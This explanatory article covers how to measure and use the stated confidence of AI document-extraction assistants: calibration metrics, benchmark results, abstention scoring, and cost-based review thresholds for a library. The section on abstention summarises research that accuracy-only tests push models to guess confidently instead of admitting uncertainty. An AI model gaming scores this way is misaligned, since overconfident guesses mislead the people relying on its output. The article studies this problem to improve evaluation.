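Assistant A's ECE is zero because its confidence and its accuracy are both 80%. Assistant B's confidence is five points too low on eight fields and twenty points too high on two, so its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. Anyone who chose by ECE alone would pick A, although a cataloguer can't tell from A's confidence which two fields are wrong.

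Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained an open model with a reward for accurate confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell. But its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, did not rise, because the model had mostly moved its stated confidence between a few values it used often.

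AUROC has the opposite weakness. If Assistant B said 51% on the right fields and 50% on the wrong ones, its AUROC would still be 1. The Brier score penalises both faults, but it also depends on accuracy, so it should be compared with a baseline. An assistant that gets a share *a* of the fields right can always score *a*(1 − *a*) by stating a confidence of *a* for every field. Assistant A does this and scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Confidence adds useful information only if the Brier score is below that baseline.

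### Bins and small samples

ECE changes with the choice of bins. If a tester puts all of Assistant B's fields into one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so ECE drops from 0.08 to zero. This happens because overconfidence on some fields cancels out underconfidence on others.

The effect on real results is usually smaller. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) calculated GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, with different numbers of bins. The result changed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 bins and 20. Most of the model's confidence scores were 90, 95 or 100, so a small shift in a bin's edge moved many answers into a different bin.

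Small samples inflate ECE. A perfectly calibrated assistant that gives ten fields 80% confidence will get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time. Its average ECE over many such tests is about 0.10, compared with 0.03 for 100 fields and 0.01 for 1,000. Assistant A's score of zero therefore needed some luck. Using more bins also inflates ECE, because 100 fields spread evenly over ten bins leave ten in each, and the average ECE is again about 0.10. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves a similar result for a squared version of ECE, whose bias becomes small only when items far outnumber bins.

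*The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew repeated samples of 50 to 500 items from a set of 771 and found that ECE varied much more in the small samples. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because samples of 500 from the same 771 items mostly overlap.

One remedy is to give every bin the same number of answers, as *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) does with 11 bins for 1,000 items. This works badly when half the answers have a stated confidence of exactly 95%, because answers with the same confidence end up in different bins. If an assistant uses only a few round numbers, a tester can give each number its own bin and merge the rare ones. A table of the number of fields and the share right at each confidence level is often more useful than the ECE. To see how much the ECE could vary by chance, the tester can recalculate it on random redraws of the documents. Redrawing single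 fields would understate the variation, because fields from one badly scanned report tend to be wrong together.

### Three ways to get a confidence

The easiest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a number in the prompt. This works with any model, but the numbers cluster near the top of the scale. When Wang and colleagues sampled three open models on maths questions, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%, and the confidence given for wrong answers also clustered near the top.

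Testers can also read the probabilities that the model gives to each token as it writes. Suppose a model writes the year 1759 one digit at a time, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.50 and 0.99. Multiplying them gives 0.49 for the whole year. Long values get low products because they have more tokens, so testers often take the geometric mean instead. Here that is the fourth root of the product, 0.83, which hides the doubtful digit. For dates and identifiers, the lowest single probability may be a better warning.

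Token probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording. A model that is certain of the publisher may still divide its probability between "Eastmere Borough Council" and "Borough Council of Eastmere". Token probabilities can also overstate confidence when a model reasons before it answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that once the reasoning has named the answer, the probability of writing it again is misleading. Some services don't provide token probabilities. Goh and Mueller (2026) had to leave them out for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*.

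The third way is to repeat the question several times with some randomness and count how often the model gives the same answer. If four of five attempts give the same publisher, the confidence is 80%. Five repeats cost five times as much to run and allow at most six different confidence values. The method also misses consistent mistakes, so a model that misreads a smudged date the same way every time will get a confidence of 100%.

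*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an almost perfect AUROC of 0.999 from ten repeats, using a score that counts how many of the ten attempts matched the correct answer. That score doesn't measure agreement between the attempts, and it can't be calculated when the assistant is in use because nobody knows the correct answer then.

#### The three methods on invoice fields

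*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) compared all three methods on 267 fields that GPT-4o had extracted from business invoices. About 73% of the values were correct, so always stating 73% confidence would give a Brier score of about 0.195.

| Source of confidence | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.705 | 0.245 | 0.253 |
| Stated number | 0.692 | 0.163 | 0.213 |
| Five repeats | 0.744 | 0.075 | 0.183 |
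| Combined score | 0.928 | 0.199 | 0.136 |
| Combined score, recalibrated | 0.928 | 0.048 | 0.094 |

The token probabilities and the stated numbers both had worse Brier scores than saying 73% every time. Repeating the question scored only slightly better than the constant 73%.

The combined score comes from a small separate program. GPT-4o reads each invoice twice, once looking for each field in turn and once listing whatever values stand out. The program then weighs 40 signals, including whether the two readings agree and how legible the scan is. Legibility alone gave an AUROC of 0.896, which suggests that many errors came from poor scans that the model could not recognise as poor.

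Recalibration uses labelled examples to replace each score with the share of answers at about that score that were right. It cut the ECE from 0.199 to 0.048. The AUROC stayed the same because recalibration hardly changes how the scores rank the answers. Poor calibration is therefore much easier to fix than poor discrimination.

Kumar works for a company that develops financial software, and the test set is small. One of the headline claims, that the most confident 80% of fields were 99.1% correct, also can't be right as written. If 73.3% of all fields were correct, those 80% could be at most 91.6% correct (73.3/80). The scores in the table don't depend on that claim.

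Goh and Mueller, who work for Cleanlab, a company that offers such scoring, have another model check the finished record and score each field from 0 to 1. The scores are meant to rank errors, so 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right. A library would have to recalibrate the scores before reading them as probabilities.

Their results also show why a whole record needs its own confidence. On a test with 56 possible fields of personal information, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right but only 46% of records completely right.

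#### Better information inside the model

Several studies suggest that models' internal activity tracks their accuracy better than their stated confidence does. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, applied a simple formula to a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing a question. The result followed the model's accuracy closely (a correlation of 0.80), but the internal pattern that matched stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. In Cacioli's tests of Gemma 3 4B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, a measure based on token probabilities had 0.701, and the best internal signal had 0.837. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced inflated confidence in two small models to a few internal components, and adjusting those components cut one model's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111. All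 of these are open models with no more than 8 billion parameters. The methods need access to a model's internals, so someone who rents an assistant from a large company can't use them.

### Confidence in words

Documents usually express confidence with hedges such as "probably" and "likely", and rarely give a percentage for each claim, so a tester has to turn the hedges into numbers before calculating any of the three measures. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools studies of how people read such words.

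| Hedge | Average reading |
|---|---|
| Very likely | 85% |
| Quite likely | 72% |
| Somewhat likely | 59% |
| Not likely | 21% |

Individual readers differ a lot around these averages. In one of the pooled studies, the middle half of people put "likely" between 55% and 85%. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), earlier research found that groups of people broadly agreed on most such words, with the notable exception of "possible".

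Using a language model to assign the numbers is risky. The same paper describes evidence that a model's reading of a hedge shifts with how plausible the model rates the statement, much more than a person's reading does. A fixed table avoids this. If the tester needs a judge model for unusual hedges, the tester can give it "X is fairly likely" instead of the real claim.

Suppose a tester checks an Eastmere briefing with six firm claims and four that say "likely".

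| Wording | Claims | Right | Share right | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 6 | 5 | 83% | 100% |
| "Likely" | 4 | 3 | 75% | 72% |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.17 + 0.4 × 0.03, or about 0.11. It falls to 0.08 if the tester treats a firm claim as 95% sure, which is just as defensible. The shares of firm and hedged claims that were right don't depend on that choice, so they belong in the results next to the ECE. The AUROC is only 0.56, because the firm claims were barely more reliable than the hedged ones. Ten claims are far too few for a real test, which would pool many briefings.

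Some hedges come from the source. If the council's report says that costs may rise and the briefing repeats this, the "may" is part of the claim and doesn't indicate the assistant's confidence. The tester should count the statement as a firm claim about what the report says.

The tester must also decide what the assistant should be confident about. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) compares confidence with whether evidence supports a claim, while *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) compares it with whether the claim is correct according to outside knowledge. If an assistant confidently repeats a misprint from the Eastmere report, its confidence is appropriate by the first standard but too high by the second.

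*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) splits a response into assertions, rates how firmly each one is worded, and compares that with how consistently the model makes the same assertion in repeated samples. An assistant could score well by firmly stating the same mistake every time.

#### Numbers for each part of a long text

Recent methods attach a confidence score to each part of a long answer. *LoVeC* (2025) trains a model to write a score after each sentence, because sentences are easier to read and take less work to score than separate claims. The drawback is that a sentence with a correct date and a wrong cost gets only one score.

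*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) starts from the finding that showing a model a claim can bias its confidence in it. The method has the model write rival claims and state its confidence in those too, then scales the numbers down if they total more than 100%. For example, if a model is 90% sure that the council published the report and 60% sure that the Environment Agency did, its confidence in the council becomes 90/150, or 60%. Compared with the best existing method, this lowered ECE by 0.055 on long biographies, and by 0.077 and 0.092 on two sets of short questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense still regard calibration in open-ended writing as unsolved, because neither "the answer" nor "correct" has an agreed definition there.

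### ConfidenceBench: the most accurate model and the best calibrated

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models in July 2026 on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model gave an answer and the probability that it was right. A volunteer with internet access answered the same questions, with one minute for each.

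The last column below is the baseline described earlier, the Brier score from stating one's overall accuracy every time.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
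| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, by a margin too small to show after rounding. Their scores varied more than that from run to run, so the test doesn't establish which of the two is better. GPT-5 at its standard setting was the best-calibrated model by ECE.

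Claude and Gemini differ more clearly when their Brier scores are compared with their baselines. Claude's stated confidence brought its score 0.079 below its baseline, and Gemini's only 0.040. Gemini did well mainly because it was right more often, while Claude was better at marking its doubtful answers. The volunteer gained the most from stating confidence (0.103), despite being less accurate than either model.

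Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 show the same pattern as the two imaginary assistants. Sonnet has the better ECE, but Opus has the better Brier score and improves more on its baseline.

Five of the 15 models did worse than a guesser who picks at random and always states 25% confidence, which gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst by far, although it was one of the newer models.

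The prompt probably helped the models by telling them that 25 means a random guess. They gave that number for many questions whose answers they couldn't know, and on such questions they were right more than a quarter of the time. A catalogue field doesn't come with four options, and there is no obvious number for a guess. The questions also came without a source document, so the test doesn't measure how well a model judges its own reading of one.

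### Overconfident on hard tests, underconfident on easy ones

In May 2026, Michael and colleagues reported that 11 models, tested on six sets of questions, were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. The size of that nine-point gap depends on the mix of hard and easy questions, because the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people show the same pattern, called the hard-easy effect.

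The clearest evidence comes from a test that varies only the difficulty. The test gives a model a person's sex and the age they have already reached. The model guesses their age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the real probability.

| Allowed error | Average confidence | Real probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
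| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The real probability rose by 82 points between the hardest version and the easiest, but confidence rose by only 46. Michael and colleagues explain this by treating confidence as a noisy signal that only partly tracks difficulty. Such a signal will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even without general overconfidence.

Models that reason before answering did much better on this test. Their confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real probability, compared with 0.48 for the others. Some may have memorised the life tables, since an automatic check found strong signs of this in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no such signs and still had an ECE of only 0.04. The hard-easy effect also remained when Michael and colleagues excluded answers that showed signs of memorisation.

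### Why calibration doesn't carry over to another task

A tester who measures calibration on easy documents may wrongly predict whether a model will be overconfident or underconfident on hard ones. The same study shows how much one model's results can change between tests.

| Test | Claude Sonnet 4: right / confident | ECE | o3: right / confident | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 97% / 92% | 0.05 | 98% / 83% | 0.15 |
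| Reading passages | 99% / 83% | 0.17 | 98% / 76% | 0.22 |
| Logic puzzles | 45% / 71% | 0.33 | 97% / 82% | 0.15 |
| Judging supplied answers | 52% / 96% | 0.45 | 52% / 54% | 0.02 |

In the last row, the models stated their confidence in answers they were given, 52% of which were correct, instead of answering the questions themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 was better calibrated than o3 on science questions and reading passages, but much worse on logic puzzles and supplied answers. On the reading passages, which are the closest of these tests to document work, both models' stated confidence was lower than their accuracy.

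A correction based on one task can make confidence scores less accurate on another. Suppose the Eastmere assistant gives 85% confidence on printed reports but is right 95% of the time, so the library adds ten points to every confidence score. On handwritten minutes, the assistant gives 75% confidence but is right 60% of the time. The correction raises that 75% to 85% and widens the gap from 15 points to 25.

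Training a model to be calibrated doesn't necessarily make its confidence match its accuracy. After such training, the model that Wang and colleagues studied had 39.1% lower accuracy on a harder maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

A score's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones may carry over to new document types better than its calibration does. When Kumar applied the combined invoice score to shop receipts without retraining, its AUROC was still 0.858, but its ECE was 0.237. Recalibrating on labelled receipts reduced the ECE to 0.025. A library that adds a new type of document can probably keep its scoring method, but should label a fresh sample to check how often answers at each confidence level are right.

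### Do people ignore stated confidence?

An assistant's calibration matters much more if readers pay attention to its confidence. The evidence suggests that they do, but that the effect on them is small and not always helpful.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Some answers came with a confidence label or percentage, some with sources, and some with neither. Confidence information and sources each had a small effect on how people saw the chatbot, including how much they trusted it, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the label.

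In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made decisions with advice from an AI system were more confident in their own decisions when the system's certainty was high, by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

More detailed displays of uncertainty don't necessarily help people find mistakes. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often but didn't help them detect its errors. Marking uncertainty about the relations between things made participants click fewer links and search the web less. They seem to have relied on the display instead of checking, which is dangerous if the AI's confidence is poorly calibrated.

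People also disagree about what the number means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer. An assistant could avoid some of this confusion by showing the test result itself, such as "cataloguers found 88 of 100 fields marked 90% to be correct". Calibration and discrimination matter even if no reader sees the number, because software can use it to choose which fields a person reviews.

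## Leaving an answer blank: scoring abstention and setting review thresholds

An assistant that isn't sure who published a report can guess, or it can abstain by leaving the field blank. A library usually prefers the blank, because a wrong publisher is much harder to spot. Most public tests give zero for both a wrong answer and a blank.

### Do tests teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such tests are a main reason why models still make things up. Their argument has three steps:

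1. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can gain a point but can't lose one.
2. Developers tune models on these tests and use the scores to choose between models.
3. Models therefore learn to guess when they are unsure.

By the arithmetic in step 1, an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and a blank earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth sometimes gave a little.

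The evidence for step 2 is thinner. The revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA's short factual questions. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but it answered nearly every question and got over three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. A developer who looked only at accuracy would pick o4-mini, the worse model, but OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini.

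Kalai and colleagues also had four models answer twice and abstain if their two answers disagreed. This reduced errors for all four but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A team judged on accuracy would have a reason to drop this method.

Step 3 is not the only explanation for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues prove that errors arise even before a model is tuned on a test. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has had only that training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other explanations. One is a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input, and the other is that people who rate answers during training prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) disputes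 the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain. That doesn't rule out human ratings as a cause alongside test scores.

### A score that makes wrong answers costly

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a blank and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score is:

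*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *q* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. At *t* = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 version misprints this as 2.)

Suppose Assistant A answers all 100 items in a test and gets 80 right. Assistant B answers 70 and gets 65 right. At *t* = 0.75, A scores 80 − 3 × 20 = 20 and B scores 65 − 3 × 5 = 50.

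| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 80 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −100 | 20 |

A has 15 more right answers than B and 15 more wrong ones. Those extra answers help only if a right answer does more good than a wrong one does harm, so the ranking changes at *t* = 0.5. At *t* = 0.9, an assistant that left everything blank would beat A by 100 points.

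The rule treats all errors as equally serious, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. A library can correct for this by setting a higher threshold for ISBNs than for page counts.

### Telling the model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the scoring rule in the prompt, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise abstain. They concede that users rarely specify a confidence threshold. This is less of a problem for a document assistant, because the team that builds it writes the prompt and can set the threshold there.

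Whether models follow such a rule is less certain. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, and the models still answered almost every question. The four models in the study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose. But when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so leaving every answer blank would have scored higher.

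Prompt wording can also affect how often a model abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B almost never abstained under the original instructions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the instructions. With 13 of them, the model abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%.

A team can also apply the threshold outside the model. Wang and colleagues asked for a confidence with each answer and discarded answers below the threshold. On a very hard exam, with a penalty of at least 10 points per error, this improved every model's score, but none of the ten models scored above zero, probably because their stated confidence was much too high. Teams using this method should recalibrate the confidence first.

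Developers can also train a model to follow a threshold, although an earlier attempt failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The training method compares several answers to one question, subtracts their average reward and divides by the spread of the rewards. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, the results are +1 and −1 whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9, so the division removes the difference that the model was supposed to learn.

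He and colleagues left out the division and limited the largest penalties. When they raised the accuracy target in the prompt from 10% to 90%, their small model's average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from 19% to 49%, and its average accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. This supports step 3 of the argument by Kalai and colleagues, since changing the scoring changed how often the model guessed. But 81% is nine points short of the target, so a team can't assume it will get the accuracy stated in the prompt.

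### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Models answer from memory, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

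The main score is 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions. This is the penalised score with *t* = 0.5, so it suits jobs where one wrong answer cancels out one right answer.

The company also publishes a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers, so the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all its answers. A model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%.

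The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores. The final column leaves out partially correct answers.

| Model | Correct | "Hallucination rate" | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 version | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 version | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max), version 1.1 | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% |

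Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's because it abstained more often. When the models did answer, they were wrong about equally often.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it covers only the questions that a model didn't get right. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, so about 37% of all its responses were wrong (86% of the remaining 43%), or 0.65 wrong answers for every right one. The website Live in the Future instead divides 86% by 57% and concludes that the model gives 1.51 wrong answers for every right one.

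Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest main score on Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in early December 2026, at 67. The best score in the 2025 paper was 4.8, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Two Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, at 8%. In June the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's page was 1%, from another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B. Tiny models know relatively few facts, so these two presumably got their low rates by declining most questions.

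The hallucination rate now also affects the company's general model ranking. Raschka, whose website catalogues language models, reports that in early November accuracy on AA-Omniscience accounted for 10% of the ranking and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and leaves 25 blank. It earns 5 points for accuracy and 2.5 for its hallucination rate of 50%. If it guesses on all 25 blanks, its hallucination rate rises to 100% and it loses the 2.5 points. Even if every guess is right, its total only returns to 7.5, so guessing on every blank can't improve its score on this part of the ranking.

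### Too few blanks and too many

An assistant should abstain when a question has no answer, however much it knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including some with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and extra training in reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally register that a problem has no solution and still fail to say so.

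*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test closer to filling in a record. In it, 57 models had to assign 200 invented species to groups by how much is known about them, and could answer "NA". The models assigned a false group 33.6% of the time, with rates from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. Every species in this part of the study was invented, so a model that always answered "NA" would have had a perfect score.

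An assistant that leaves every field blank makes no errors but is useless. Its score of zero would still have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the first AA-Omniscience results, where only three scored higher. Jackson and colleagues note that no real model came close to abstaining on every question, since even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of them. A test report should therefore give the share of fields the assistant filled in as well as its error rate.

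To find out whether an assistant abstains too much, a tester can ask it for its best guess on every field it left blank. Suppose it left 30 blank. If 15 of the guesses are right, it was right to abstain at *t* = 0.75, because half is well below three quarters. If 27 are right, answering would have earned it 27 − 3 × 3 = 18 more points. The tester should leave out fields marked null, because a null counts as an answer.

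### Choosing which fields a person reviews

A library can use the same reasoning to decide which fields to send to a cataloguer. It needs a risk-coverage curve, where coverage is the share of fields accepted without review and risk is the error rate among those fields. As the confidence threshold rises, coverage falls, and risk should fall too if the assistant's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For the model trained by He and colleagues, coverage fell from 81% to 51% and risk fell from 32% to 19%.

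Suppose the Eastmere library checks 1,000 fields by hand and groups them by the assistant's confidence. Reviewing a field costs £1 and always finds any error, while a missed error costs £12 to correct later. In the last three columns, the library accepts the groups in that row and every row above it, and reviews the rest.

| Confidence | Fields | Wrong | Coverage | Risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
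| 95% or more | 500 | 5 | 50% | 1.0% | £560 |
| 90–94% | 200 | 8 | 70% | 1.9% | £456 |
| 80–89% | 150 | 15 | 85% | 3.3% | £486 |
| 60–79% | 100 | 25 | 95% | 5.6% | £686 |
| Below 60% | 50 | 27 | 100% | 8.0% | £960 |

The cheapest choice is to review every field below 90%. Reviewing all 1,000 would cost £1,000, slightly more than reviewing none.

The library can also find the threshold without adding up the totals. A review is worth its cost when:

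chance of an error > cost of a review / cost of an error

Here the review threshold is an error rate of 1/12, or 8.3%. Fields in the 80–89% group are worth reviewing because 10% of them are wrong, but fields in the 90–94% group aren't, because only 4% are wrong.

The comparison must use the error rate within each group, not the risk in the table. With a threshold of 80%, the group just above the threshold has a 10% error rate, which is higher than 8.3%. The risk in the table is only 3.3% because it is an average that includes 500 very reliable fields.

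The labelled sample also has to be large enough. With 15 errors in 150 fields, the true error rate for the 80–89% group could plausibly be between 6% and 16%, so the library can't yet be sure that reviewing this group saves money. It can be much surer about the fields below 80%.

The best threshold also depends on the field. If a wrong page count costs £2, a review is worth its cost only when the chance of an error is above 50%, which in this example means reviewing page counts below 60% confidence. If a wrong ISBN costs £50, the cut-off falls to a 2% chance of error, and the library should review every ISBN below 95% confidence.

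Reviewers miss errors too. If they catch only 80%, each review prevents less harm, so the cut-off for a £12 error rises from 8.3% to 10.4%. The 80–89% group would then no longer be worth reviewing.

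## What general benchmark scores say about a particular task

A general benchmark is a public test meant to compare models across many uses. Teams often use such scores to choose the model behind a document assistant. Their reasoning usually goes like this:

1. A general score measures a broad ability.
2. That ability drives performance on this task.
3. So the model with the higher general score will do this task better.

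The evidence is good enough to justify using general scores to draw up a shortlist, but not to choose between the models on it.

### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for different types. (Epoch also gives these last two figures the other way round, probably by mistake.)

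Even a correlation of about 0.7 leaves room for surprises. Suppose five models rank A, B, C, D, E on a general test and B, C, A, D, E at cataloguing. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then:

correlation = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 6 / 120 = 0.7

The best model on the general test ranks third at cataloguing. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 between the two tests means that, for two randomly chosen models, the one that scores higher on the general test also scores higher at cataloguing about 77% of the time.

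That figure is probably too high for a buyer comparing current models. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering many years of models tend to agree more, because a 2019 model will rank below a 2025 model on almost any test. Some pairs of benchmarks also had only five models in common.

### How an index merges many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Few models have scores on all of them, so the method relies on the benchmarks that models share. If model A has scores on benchmarks 1 and 2, and model B has scores on benchmarks 2 and 3, their scores on benchmark 2 show which model is stronger, which helps to show whether benchmark 3 is harder than benchmark 1.

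Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from educational testing. For a model with capability *C*, on a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope *α*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the benchmark's slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability index of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. The program estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together by fitting them to the published scores.

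The scale is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a five-point lead doesn't correspond to any particular number of catalogue errors. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a highly specialised model may also have a low index despite being very good in its own field. A library should therefore include any specialised cataloguing products in its shortlist, whatever their index.

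### One ability or many?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single dimension accounted for about half the variance in benchmark scores. A second, much weaker dimension distinguished models that were good at acting as agents but worse at vision and advanced maths. It was named "Claudiness" because most of those models were versions of Claude.

Epoch gives two possible explanations for the large first dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs many unrelated tasks, so improving it helps with all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Epoch acknowledges that the "Claudiness" dimension is slight evidence for the contingent world.

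If general benchmark scores reflect a deep underlying ability, a model with better scores should also be better at cataloguing seventeenth-century dissertations. It might not be if performance depends on what developers train for, because few have a reason to train for that task. Epoch suggests testing this with an uncontaminated benchmark of an unusual task. A library could run a small version of that test by trying several models on its own old dissertations.

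Another reason for caution is that the dominant factor in results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard seemed to be mostly a proxy for model size (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). Size may matter less among the large commercial models that a buyer is likely to compare. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that Epoch's index measures a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which is related to capability but not the same thing.

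### Does a benchmark measure what its name suggests?

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A test called "document understanding" has low construct validity if models can pass it by spotting keywords.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences.

| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
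|---|---|
| Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Give evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
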